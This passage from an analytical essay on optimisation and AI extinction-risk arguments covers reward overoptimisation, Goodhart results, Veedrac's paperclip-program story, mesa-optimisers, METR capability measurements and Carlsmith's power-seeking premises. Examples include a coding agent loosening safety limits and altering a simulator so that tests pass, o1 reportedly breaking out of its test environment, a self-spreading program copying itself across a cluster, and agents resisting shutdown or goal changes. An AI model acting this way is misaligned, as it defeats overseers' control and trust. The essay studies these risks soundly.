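Best-of-n is the closest thing in these experiments to pure optimisation. The selection step doesn't predict anything or plan anything, and it doesn't learn from one question to the next. Its divergence has an exact formula:

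KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Choosing the better of two answers gives 0.19 nats, the best of 1,000 gives 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives 10.0. Keeping the best of 60,000 answers amounts to about 16 bits of optimisation power, and each further bit requires doubling the number of answers.

So it takes a great deal of sampling to do much damage. If the gold score peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 answers, then by the fitted formula it returns to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million answers.

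The method also can't find anything that the model wouldn't have written anyway. If the model produces a dangerous answer once in a trillion attempts, the best of 60,000 is dangerous at most 6 times in 100 million, even if the proxy always ranks dangerous answers first. In general, if p is the chance that a single answer is dangerous:

chance that the selected answer is dangerous ≤ n × p

This limit is a problem for the hard version. One round of selection turns up extreme results only if the source already produces them fairly often. Processes that repeat selection, starting each round from the last round's winners, can go much further. Evolution and reinforcement learning both work this way, and in reinforcement learning each step modifies the model left by the previous one. Gao and colleagues found that divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, but only with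 the logarithm of the number of samples. Defenders of the hard version should therefore attribute dangerous search power to training rather than sampling.

### Later measurements

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits results from these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score, and fits them considerably better than a simple quadratic curve does.

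Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developers allow, the improvement grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation and held for both best-of-n and another method.

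The rule implies that extra data quickly becomes less useful. Once log M is the smaller term, doubling the improvement means multiplying log M by four, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The rule also implies that developers should let the divergence grow only about as fast as log M. Allowing less would miss improvements that the data would support, while allowing more would risk overoptimising. The rule limits how large the benefit can be, but it doesn't show how bad the answers become when developers ignore it.

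Developers can also collect new judgements during training. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same training into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add β × d × log k to the final gold score. Retraining the reward model in this way is a practical form of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to keep updating the proxy.

### Light and heavy tails

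How far a proxy leads us astray depends on how often it makes enormous mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy score as the sum of true value and an error:

proxy score = true value + error

The errors have light tails if the probability of very large ones falls at least exponentially with size, as with people's heights, and heavy tails if it falls more slowly, as with financial returns.

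Suppose that true value and error are independent and follow the same bell curve. On average, half of any high score is then true value, so an answer that scores 10 is worth about 5. The proxy score is too high, but harder optimisation still produces better answers. Now suppose instead that the errors have heavy tails, while true value still follows the bell curve. A true value of 10 is extremely rare, but an error of 10 may occur once in a hundred answers, so nearly every high-scoring answer is an ordinary one with a large error. As the required score rises, the average true value of the answers that pass falls back to that of an answer picked at random. The argument assumes only a rule that keeps answers above a threshold, so it doesn't require an agent.

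Limiting the divergence, a standard precaution in training, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model gives its usual answers 99.9% of the time, and otherwise gives answers that the proxy overrates by at least 10,000 points. This raises its average score by at least 10 points. If errors that large originally occurred once in 100 million answers, the divergence is only about a hundredth of a nat. If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the divergence is about 50,000 nats, which no sensible limit would allow. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are heavy-tailed, the score can rise arbitrarily high while the divergence shrinks towards zero and true value stays where it started.

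They also looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. They examined the scores of tens of thousands of texts and ran an automated search for unusually high-scoring ones. Most of the evidence pointed to light tails, although one set of random texts gave an ambiguous result. The search didn't cover every possible text, so it could have missed rare ones with extreme scores.

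Light-tailed errors that are unrelated to true value should not cause overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true value. In their example, the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes large random errors about middling ones. The proxy is unbiased and its errors are light-tailed, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers, because large errors are more common than equally large true values. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

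In this work, "catastrophic" means only that optimisation achieves nothing, and people end up with answers no better than the original model's. That might waste a company's money, but the original model presumably posed no threat to anyone's life.

### From lost value to extinction

Carlsmith sets out a similar argument in an essay in his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Suppose a slightly wrong measure of value agrees with the right one across familiar cases. Extreme optimisation searches a far larger space, in which the two may no longer be related. If so, the outcome that scores best on the wrong measure is, by the right one, no better on average than an outcome picked at random. This result is much worse in Carlsmith's case, where a random pick from every possible arrangement of matter is a world with nobody in it, than in Kwa and colleagues' case, where a random pick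 is an ordinary answer from a chatbot.

The argument for extinction risk therefore depends on what the search can choose from. If it can choose only among paragraphs, the worst result is a bad paragraph, unless somebody acts on it.

Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, and that we would need to know much more about when and why the two measures diverge. He cites an objection by the researcher Katja Grace to Yudkowsky's examples of small mistakes, such as a future without boredom or without consciousness. Each example removes one very particular thing, so they don't show that every small mistake would be as bad.

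Carlsmith also applies the argument to people. If any small difference in values is fatal under extreme optimisation, two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of pleasure should each regard the other as little better than a paperclip maximiser. He thinks many people would do far better than that with the future. If he is right, some small differences are survivable, and we need a reason to think that the difference between an AI's values and ours is not one of them.

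*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* contains the most recent formal version of the worry. It compares two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot that moves at random will fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that skilfully pursues a random goal may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The paper counts an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the two, which need not involve anyone's death. It then proves a lower limit on how much information about human preferences a fixed objective must contain to be safe:

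information needed ≈ bits to pick out one safe outcome × number of safe outcomes needed

The objective has to cover more than one safe outcome because any particular outcome may turn out to be impossible. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, the objective has to cover about a million safe outcomes.

The size of the limit depends on how finely we divide up the possibilities. If 20 bits are enough to specify a safe outcome and the objective must cover a million of them, the total is about 20 million bits, roughly the size of a phone photo. In the paper's own example, an outcome is the complete future record of a coding agent's work, so specifying one might take terabytes, and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of them.

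The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome tells us nothing about any other. The paper relaxes this by grouping similar outcomes, but then assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. That seems too strict, because "the lights stay on and nobody is hurt" describes an enormous group of outcomes, and at least one of them is almost always attainable. An objective that could distinguish such a group from other outcomes wouldn't need a million alternatives.

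Another result in the paper, called Goldilocks' Law, is more hopeful. Even with very little information about what people want, there is an objective that improves things as long as optimisation stays weak enough. This resembles the left-hand side of Gao and colleagues' curves.

Besides a bad objective, the paper's catastrophes require an agent that knows how the world works and chooses whatever policy scores best. In one illustration, a coding agent for an electricity company is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. It loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Together, these changes risk a huge blackout. That agent has a good deal of intelligence and at least some agency.

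### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what it would take to settle the matter. They define Extinction-level Goodhart's Law as the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction. They then set out a representative argument for it:

- **A1.** People can't specify their values perfectly, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of basic physics.
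- **A2.** Unless something prevents it, a wrongly specified goal creates incentives to disrupt the environment, because almost anything in it can serve as a resource.
- **A3.** Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings. People would also resist, which gives the AI a reason to remove them first.
- **A4.** Restrictions won't hold back a sufficiently powerful agent. It could work through people or institutions, build copies of itself or other tools, dismantle the restrictions, or do something that nobody foresaw.

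To illustrate A4, they imagine a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could promise somebody power in return for help, build a second robot that was never given that order, or rub out the chalk.

Their main question is what a mathematical model must contain to test an argument of this kind. They compare it to asking whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon can't help, however elegant it is. By the same reasoning, a model of A1 to A4 must meet the following conditions:

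- The things people care about are not basic building blocks of the model, so "harm" can't simply be a button that the agent may press.
- The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcome stands for human extinction.
- There is at least one way round restrictions, such as other agents to influence or the ability to make copies.
- Its designers tried to make it reasonably accurate.

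A rigorous proof also requires that experts can work out the best strategy for each goal and show that it is nearly optimal. The real world meets every condition except this one. The ten-unit example is easy to solve, but a and b are basic building blocks, and the example has nothing to dismantle and no restriction to get round. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, no outcome represents extinction.

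Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model rich enough to test the whole argument will be too complicated to solve, and that a decisive experiment might require an AI powerful enough to be dangerous. They therefore take no position on whether the law is true, and suggest that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the risk, if it is real. They think researchers might make progress by studying parts of the problem separately. The theorem and the experiments above are best read as studies of one such part, since they bear on what follows from an imperfect measure (A1) and hardly at all on the remaining steps.

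Kovarik and colleagues examine what they call the weak version of the law, in which extinction follows only in the limit of extreme optimisation. Even a proof of it wouldn't show that a real system could cause extinction, because they don't estimate how much optimisation that would take or whether any real system could reach it. Training algorithms already adjust millions or billions of numbers far better than a person could, but if an algorithm has only labelled photographs to learn from, more optimisation gives a better classifier of photographs and no information about power stations or people. The law matters in practice only if dangerous behaviour appears at a level of optimisation that somebody will reach, in a system with enough information about the world to affect it.

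The paper also assumes an agent from the outset. It is about the accidental creation or release of a powerful agentic AI with the wrong goals, although its authors expect that risks spread across a whole society would be just as hard to model. Without the agent, A1 and A3 would still hold, apart from the point in A3 about removing people first. A2 refers to incentives, so a defender of the hard version would have to replace it with a claim about plans, like the one in the random-plan argument.

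A4 is the hardest step to defend, because persuading a guard or building a second robot is what an agent does when something blocks its goal. A defender can reply that the measure leaves out restrictions too, so a strong enough search will return plans that ignore them. But someone or something still has to carry out those plans.

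## How a system that is not an agent can produce one

A plan can do without an executor if it is itself a program, able to act once somebody runs it. Veedrac (2022) tells a story about such a plan in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*.

The story is about a text predictor in the style of GPT-3, with better intuition than any human who has ever lived. Its builder has read the arguments about AI risk and has a list of reasons not to worry:

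- The model has no wants, because nothing in its training rewarded gathering resources.
- It has no memory, and a single pass through the network is worth about ten seconds of human thought.
- It works from the same knowledge as everyone else, so people can check its ideas.
- It has no conception of itself as a real thing, and no reason to care whether a question is about fact or fiction.
- It doesn't know the date, where it is or whom it works for.
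- It is a pile of special-purpose tricks and not a general reasoner.

### The paperclip program

The builder wants a lot of paperclips by tomorrow and asks the model for the best way to get them. The model suggests buying them online. The builder asks for a better way, and the model writes a program a few lines long. The program would query the model for a list of ideas, then query it again in a separate session for each idea, asking for code to carry it out. It would then run each piece of code without showing it to anyone.

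So far the model has only written text. Veedrac points out that this required no hidden motive, only recognising that language models can turn simple ideas into code and that a program could use a language model. The command for querying the model is a plausible guess, since the model has no information about how anyone runs it. The builder reads the program, decides not to run it and goes back to the first suggestion.

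Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the builder had run it. The code might have crashed, or placed some unwanted orders. In the worst case, one session detects that the others are badly coordinated and writes code to fix that. Later code rebuilds the original program so that it can be changed, then starts copies on other machines in the builder's cluster. One branch starts storing its results in a database, becomes far better organised than the rest and shuts them down. The model is no cleverer than before, but it is now part of a growing system that searches for paperclips and acts on what it finds.

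A great deal has to go right for this to happen. Veedrac's answer is that only one branch has to survive. If there are N branches, and each has an independent chance p of working, then:

chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of a thousand branches has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. That figure assumes the branches are independent, but the same model writes all of them and will tend to repeat its mistakes. If they all fail for the same reason, a thousand branches are no better than one. The story also doesn't explain how a cluster full of programs kills the builder.

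### The tiger and its teeth

In Veedrac's title, the tiger is optimisation, the source of the danger, and the teeth are agents, the means that optimisation leads to. Training made the model good at answering questions in general. Building an agent is a very good answer to the question of how to get a lot of paperclips, so a model that is good enough at answering questions will produce that answer.

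Forbidding this answer doesn't help much, according to Veedrac. If the builder tells the model not to query itself, the next best answer is a program that queries some other model. If the builder asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the model may help to invent self-replicating nanotechnology, which somebody could use to kill everyone. Even help with ordinary technology might lead to better computers, which make it easier for someone else to build a dangerous AI. Veedrac compares this to the discovery of DNA, which brought bioweapons closer even though nobody made the discovery for that purpose.

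In the discussion under the story, Veedrac added that agency is mainly a way of using power, not a source of it. A dog, for example, is an agent, but its agency doesn't make it dangerous.

This position lies between the hard and soft versions. Veedrac expects an agent to do the killing, as in a soft version, but denies that people can avoid the danger by building something that isn't an agent. The story also relies heavily on intelligence, since Veedrac grants that the model worked out what the program would do and how that related to the question. The model could foresee consequences without having any goal in the world. The story is therefore about intelligence producing agency, and gives little support to the claim that mindless optimisation is enough.

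### Are highly optimised outputs dangerous?

One reader objected that most extremely optimised outputs are harmless. Measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom might take dangerous equipment, but the result is only a number on paper.

The reply was that measuring the wood is safe because the output is a number, which leaves little room for anything else. Newton's method of solving equations is safe for the same reason, even though it finds answers very efficiently. A search for the shortest program that would get the wood measured covers a much larger space, and some of the programs in it would have dangerous effects on the world.

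Another participant tried to explain why large spaces are dangerous. Human life depends on a great many quantities, such as temperature and the virulence of viruses, staying within narrow ranges. Even an aim as mild-sounding as keeping the oxygen in the air at exactly 21.456% would take enormous interference. On this view, perfectly optimising any one quantity should leave the world looking like a random pick from all the ways it could be.

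That conclusion is too strong, because the danger depends on how demanding the target is as well as on how many things the search can change. A cook can make a dumpling that weighs one kilogram to the nearest gram without affecting the oxygen supply, but getting it right to the nearest atom might take a whole industry. The builder's first request was so undemanding that an online shop could meet it. The program appeared only after the builder asked for something better.

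### Byrnes's two levels

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the danger needs a particular kind of optimisation. Byrnes (2019), in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, proposes a system that predicts the world but has no representation of itself. In the discussion that followed, he distinguished three cases:

- **No optimisation.** Actions with good consequences, by some fixed standard, happen no more often than chance. His example is a rock.
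- **Level 1.** Such actions are no more common than chance at first, but tend to be repeated once they have occurred. Bacteria evolve in this way.
- **Level 2.** Such actions are more common than chance from the start, because of foresight and planning, as in humans.

Byrnes also separates what happens inside a computation from what happens in the physical world. A chess program looks ahead only through chess positions, so it cannot consider unplugging its opponent. He thinks the unusual danger comes from Level 2 optimisation that searches through real-world causes. In his view, this requires a model of the world and some knowledge of how the system's own computations affect it.

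A critic replied with a story about a program that only tries to fill computer memory with zeros. By luck, it triggers a security flaw that lets it write to more memory. Certain network requests then turn out to return zeros, so it floods the internet with those requests. Eventually it produces enough radiation to kill all life on Earth. The critic admitted that this takes a lot of luck, but pointed out that evolution produced humans without foresight.

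Evolution could produce complex animals partly because many of the small steps towards them were useful in themselves, an advantage this program might not have. Suppose that a security flaw can be exploited only with one particular string of 100 bits, and that a nearly correct string achieves nothing. A program making a billion random attempts a second would need, on average, thousands of times the age of the universe to find the string. Level 1 optimisation is much more powerful when partial success is rewarded, so Byrnes's distinction is a good but fallible guide to the danger.

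A predictor can also influence the world without foresight. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the example of a highly trusted oracle that predicts a rise in share prices. People buy because of the prediction, and prices rise. If developers kept retraining the oracle on its accuracy, the retraining would favour self-fulfilling predictions. This is Level 1 optimisation acting through real events, although its reach depends on how much people trust the oracle.

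Veedrac's model meets half of Byrnes's condition. It takes real-world causes into account when predicting what a program would do, but has almost no information about itself. If the program still worked, the model's lack of self-knowledge would not be enough protection. Byrnes has a partial answer, which is not to ask his oracle for the best way to do anything. He would instead ask for the least improbable scenario in which people with no access to AI oracles cure cancer. That scenario probably involves scientists combining two therapies rather than a swarm of programs.

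This is an advantage of asking for predictions instead of plans. But Byrnes accepts that the oracle might describe a treatment without mentioning that the treatment would start a plague, and he relies on follow-up questions to catch this. Another participant doubted that anyone could tell in advance whether a system would lack a model of itself, and Byrnes withdrew one of his examples. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a design with a similar aim, which limits a system's goals and affordances while increasing its intelligence.

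### Nobody has to run the program

The most obvious objection is that the builder can choose not to run the program, which is what happens in the story. Veedrac acknowledges that this counts in favour of systems that aren't agents. An intelligent agent that needed someone to run its code would try to make that happen, whereas the predictor just stops.

However, this protection depends on every user reading the program before running it. If a million people received such programs and one in ten thousand ran theirs unread, a hundred programs would be running. People would also have a reason to run them, since they asked for a program that gets results.

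*Tools want to become agents* makes a similar argument about an AI that only suggests plans. A good plan makes the most effective use of the resources of whoever controls the AI, including the AI itself. For many goals, the best plan is therefore to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. A commenter objected that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would have no reason to create such an agent. The reply was that the tool could suggest a plan that turns it into an agent and then stop.

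That reply is correct, but it shows only that the plan is possible. Whether it is the best plan depends on how the user scores plans, and a user could score autonomous programs very low. Another commenter raised the more practical difficulty that people may gradually make a tool more like an agent, because each change seems like a good idea.

### Why people turn tools into agents

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition will push people in this direction even if no AI ever suggests it. A tool AI gives information, and a person decides what to do with it. As the tool gets faster, the person accounts for more and more of the delay. Even an instant tool can't speed up the whole process beyond this limit:

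greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ the person's share of the original time

If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed. If the person accounts for a tenth of the delay, the system can become at most ten times as fast. A rival can avoid this limit by removing the person.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans and computers play as a team, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later they mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, victories increasingly came from human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

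Gwern also points out that a tool can have large effects through the people who use it. Navigation apps don't drive anyone's car, but so many drivers follow their directions that the apps can make traffic worse. The hard version needs examples like this, because the people carrying out the directions are ordinary and each has a sensible reason to comply. Such examples still fall far short of a catastrophe, and drivers can notice a traffic jam.

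Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as more useful. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and when to look something up. It can also match any tool by declining to act, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This last argument is valid if the agent can learn when not to act, but it doesn't show that the agent's advantage is large. Language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting fixed collections of text, without choosing what to learn from.

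Building better tools may not be the cautious option if agents are coming anyway. *LLMs as a planning overhang* suggests that language models which plan well but don't act will speed things up once agents arrive. It raises the possibility that people should hurry to build agents before the tools become too good at planning. Hurrying would be reckless if Gwern is wrong and governments or companies can keep AI systems as tools.

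### Agents that form during training

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how an optimiser might form inside a network. Training searches for a network that does well on some measure. On varied tasks, the best network might be one that itself runs a search, because a compact search procedure can handle situations that a stored list of responses would miss. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its internal objective need only have produced good results during training, so it may differ from the measure the developers chose. The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception.

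Byrnes makes a related distinction between the algorithm that selects a model and the model itself. He thinks researchers understand gradient descent reasonably well, but he is "loath to say anything" about what the resulting predictor is or will do.

A learned optimiser isn't necessarily an agent, but it becomes dangerous if it searches over actions in the world, which is Byrnes's condition again. The 2019 paper is theoretical and doesn't report finding a mesa-optimiser in a real network. According to Gwern, agency can also appear in a more ordinary way, as when GPT-3 learned to imitate agents just by predicting text, because so much text is about people pursuing goals.

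### From the 2022 story to the systems of late 2026

Several of the builder's reassurances no longer apply to leading AI systems. The clearest evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. METR fits a curve that can be written as:

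chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, h was about 2 hours 17 minutes. If k were 1, GPT-5 would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a human 34 minutes and 20% of tasks that take nine hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

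The ten seconds in Veedrac's story refer to a single pass through the network. GPT-5's horizon is about 800 times as long, but METR measures it by testing the model together with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and feeds the results of each step back to it. The scaffold does much the same job as the paperclip program. A system can therefore complete long tasks even if each pass is short, and it can look up the date or inspect the computer it is using.

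Developers have also changed the training. Veedrac's builder expected no coordination between sessions because predicting text would never reward it. Developers now use reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this for the gains in coding and mathematics. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that task lengths have grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of computing spending.

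These figures should be treated with some caution. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR says that agents do worse when people judge their work as a whole. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart implies.

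On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that in one task models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. This bears on the worst ending of Veedrac's story, because deciding which changes would improve a sprawling system of programs is harder than counting paperclips and takes the kind of judgement that models still seem to lack.

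### Accident or design?

These systems have agency mostly because developers built it in. They wrote the scaffolds, connected the tools and chose to train models on long tasks. Gwern's economic argument predicted this better than Veedrac's story. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

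The supplement also claims that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whatever their developers intend. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. But OpenAI had already given o1 the means to act, so the episode shows an agent doing something unplanned rather than a tool unexpectedly becoming one. The same is true of the AI hacking incidents of 2026, in which developers had deliberately set the systems up as agents but hadn't asked for the break-ins.

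The source of agency matters for policy because companies could leave agency out, with some drawbacks, if it came only from design. If it also comes from training for effectiveness, they might have to make their systems less effective too.

People still direct AI's work, even at a leading AI company. METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in one year, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Much of that acceleration came from people using AI as a research assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found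 most informative, so outsiders can't easily check these conclusions.

Veedrac's mechanism is now hard to observe, because we can't tell from a system that already runs its own code whether a mere predictor would have produced an agent. A fair test would be to take a model trained only to predict text, give it no tools, and count how often its best answers to ordinary requests are programs that keep acting on their own.

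## Carlsmith's argument from planning agents that seek power

Veedrac's story has to explain how a predictor could give rise to an agent. Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* begins with the agent and works out in detail how it could lead to catastrophe, which makes it the fullest soft version of AI risk. The report is about APS systems, which have three properties:

- Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as science, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
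- Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or losing power. The system could work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it tried to stop people switching it off.

Carlsmith needs all three properties because a system that lacks any one of them would have no motive for taking power, no understanding that it could, or no means of doing so. AlphaGo is an agentic planner but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. A text predictor that writes an excellent business plan may contain a lot of knowledge about power, but it isn't an agentic planner unless it chose its words to promote an objective. An ordinary person who dreams of ruling the world has a plan and understands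 power, but lacks the ability to gain enough power to carry out the plan.

The definition is otherwise loose. An APS system doesn't have to match humans at everything, plan all the time or have long-term goals. It could also consist of many smaller systems, none of which plans by itself.

Carlsmith cares about agency mainly because it affects people's chances of stopping the damage. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An agent that wants power would work against the people trying to contain it, and might be more skilled than they are.

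### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, all about what happens by 2070. In 2021 he gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
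| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith's main doubt about the second premise is that collections of specialised systems might do the work without planning agents. His doubts about the third are larger. Training that penalises visible attempts to gain power might do much to prevent them, and companies have reasons not to deploy a system they distrust. But a system might hide its objectives, and competition might push companies to deploy it anyway. He also thinks there is a big gap between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, and the loss of all human power.

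Carlsmith warns readers not to put much weight on his overall estimate. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high probabilities for the premises. He also treats it as a lower bound on the probability of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI, because one could happen even if some of the six premises were false.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Fairly small changes to the premises are enough to double the original total. For example, raising the third and fifth from 40% to 57% each would bring it to about 10.4%. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he described the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future as "double-digit". This isn't strictly a revision of the earlier figure, because it covers AI in general and has no deadline.

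### What is left without an agent

If companies built very capable systems that answer questions and make predictions but have no objectives, the first premise would be easier to satisfy, since the systems would need fewer properties. People would still want to build them, but Carlsmith's reasons for the second premise would no longer apply, because those reasons are about the usefulness of planning. The third premise compares systems by what their objectives lead them to do, so it would not apply to these systems.

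If AI systems don't plan, the fourth premise no longer explains the damage, because it attributes the damage to systems that seek power as a result of faulty objectives. The damage could still happen without planning. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19, which is caused by a virus that cannot plan, cost the United States about $16 trillion.

Removing agency from the argument weakens the fifth premise most. The damage would have to keep growing until people lose power permanently, even though nothing is trying to defeat their efforts to stop it. Carlsmith finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice such a problem and correct it in time. He grants that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy than nuclear contamination. A pathogen can evolve resistance to a drug without foreseeing anything, so a process can resist correction without being an agent. However, pathogens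 do this by reproducing, varying and undergoing selection, and a defender of the hard version would have to show that an AI system does something similar.

The sixth premise is unaffected, because permanent loss of power would be just as bad whatever caused it.

In a footnote, Carlsmith sketches a version of the argument that doesn't mention agency. Suppose training has produced a system that brings about a certain outcome in a wide range of complicated situations. If we expect this behaviour to carry over to a new situation, and gaining power there would bring about the outcome, we should expect the system to gain power.

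The argument depends on whether the behaviour carries over from training to new situations. A system without foresight would tend to repeat what worked in training, and its developers presumably never rewarded it for seizing a power station. A planner could work out for itself that seizing one would help it achieve its goal. This comparison supports Carlsmith's view that the argument is strongest if something like planning develops.

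### Omohundro's drives and Ngo's second species

Carlsmith's explanation for power-seeking is instrumental convergence, an idea that goes back to Stephen Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Bostrom later developed it into a list of five subgoals:

- staying in existence
- keeping the same goals
- improving one's own thinking
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

Russell illustrates the first by remarking that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The second follows similarly. If an agent wants to make a company profitable and somebody changes its goal to planting trees, the company will probably make less profit, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change.

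Carlsmith considers Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) the earlier analysis most like his own. It starts from what Ngo calls the second species argument, which compares building AIs more intelligent than people to creating a species that could displace us. Humans now control the fate of chimpanzees, and the usual explanation is human intelligence. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. Humans also have a say in how AI develops, which chimpanzees never had in human evolution.

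Ngo also discusses AIs that value power for its own sake because having power was correlated with success during training. This resembles Paul Christiano's account of influence-seeking systems. Carlsmith concentrates on power as a means to other goals, which requires weaker assumptions about training but stronger ones about the system's ability to plan.

His example is an OpenAI experiment in which AIs played hide-and-seek in a simulated world containing blocks and ramps. The researchers rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team got any reward for touching the objects, but both learned to control them. The hiders barricaded themselves in with blocks, the seekers used a ramp to get over the barricade, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away first.

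The experiment shows that AIs can learn to control resources without anyone directly rewarding them for it. It is weaker evidence about agents because, as Carlsmith says, it isn't clear how much planning the AIs did. Training could have found the trick with the ramp by trial and error. The researchers also seem to have designed the game to see whether tool use would emerge, so they had no reason to discourage it.

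People are a possible counterexample to the claim that planning agents seek power, since most of them don't try to rule the world. Carlsmith replies that this depends on their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, because the effort is so unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An AI with greater abilities than ours might find many kinds of power as easy to get as that cheque.

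### What Turner's theorem proves

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the link between goals and power on a mathematical footing in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A policy is a rule that says what to do in each situation, and an optimal policy is one that earns the most reward. The following decision tree shows the main idea:

```
start --- switch off --- off for good
      \
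       -- stay on --- A, B or C
```

The agent first chooses whether to stay on. If it does, it then chooses A, B or C and remains there. Suppose only the long run matters and the four final states have different rewards. The best policy is then to go to the state with the highest reward.

Now swap the rewards among the four states in every possible way. There are 24 arrangements. The off state has the highest reward in 6 of them, and A, B or C has it in the other 18. The best policy therefore avoids shutdown in three-quarters of the arrangements, whatever the four rewards were. If staying on leads to n possible final states and switching off leads to one:

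share of arrangements that favour staying on = n ÷ (n + 1)

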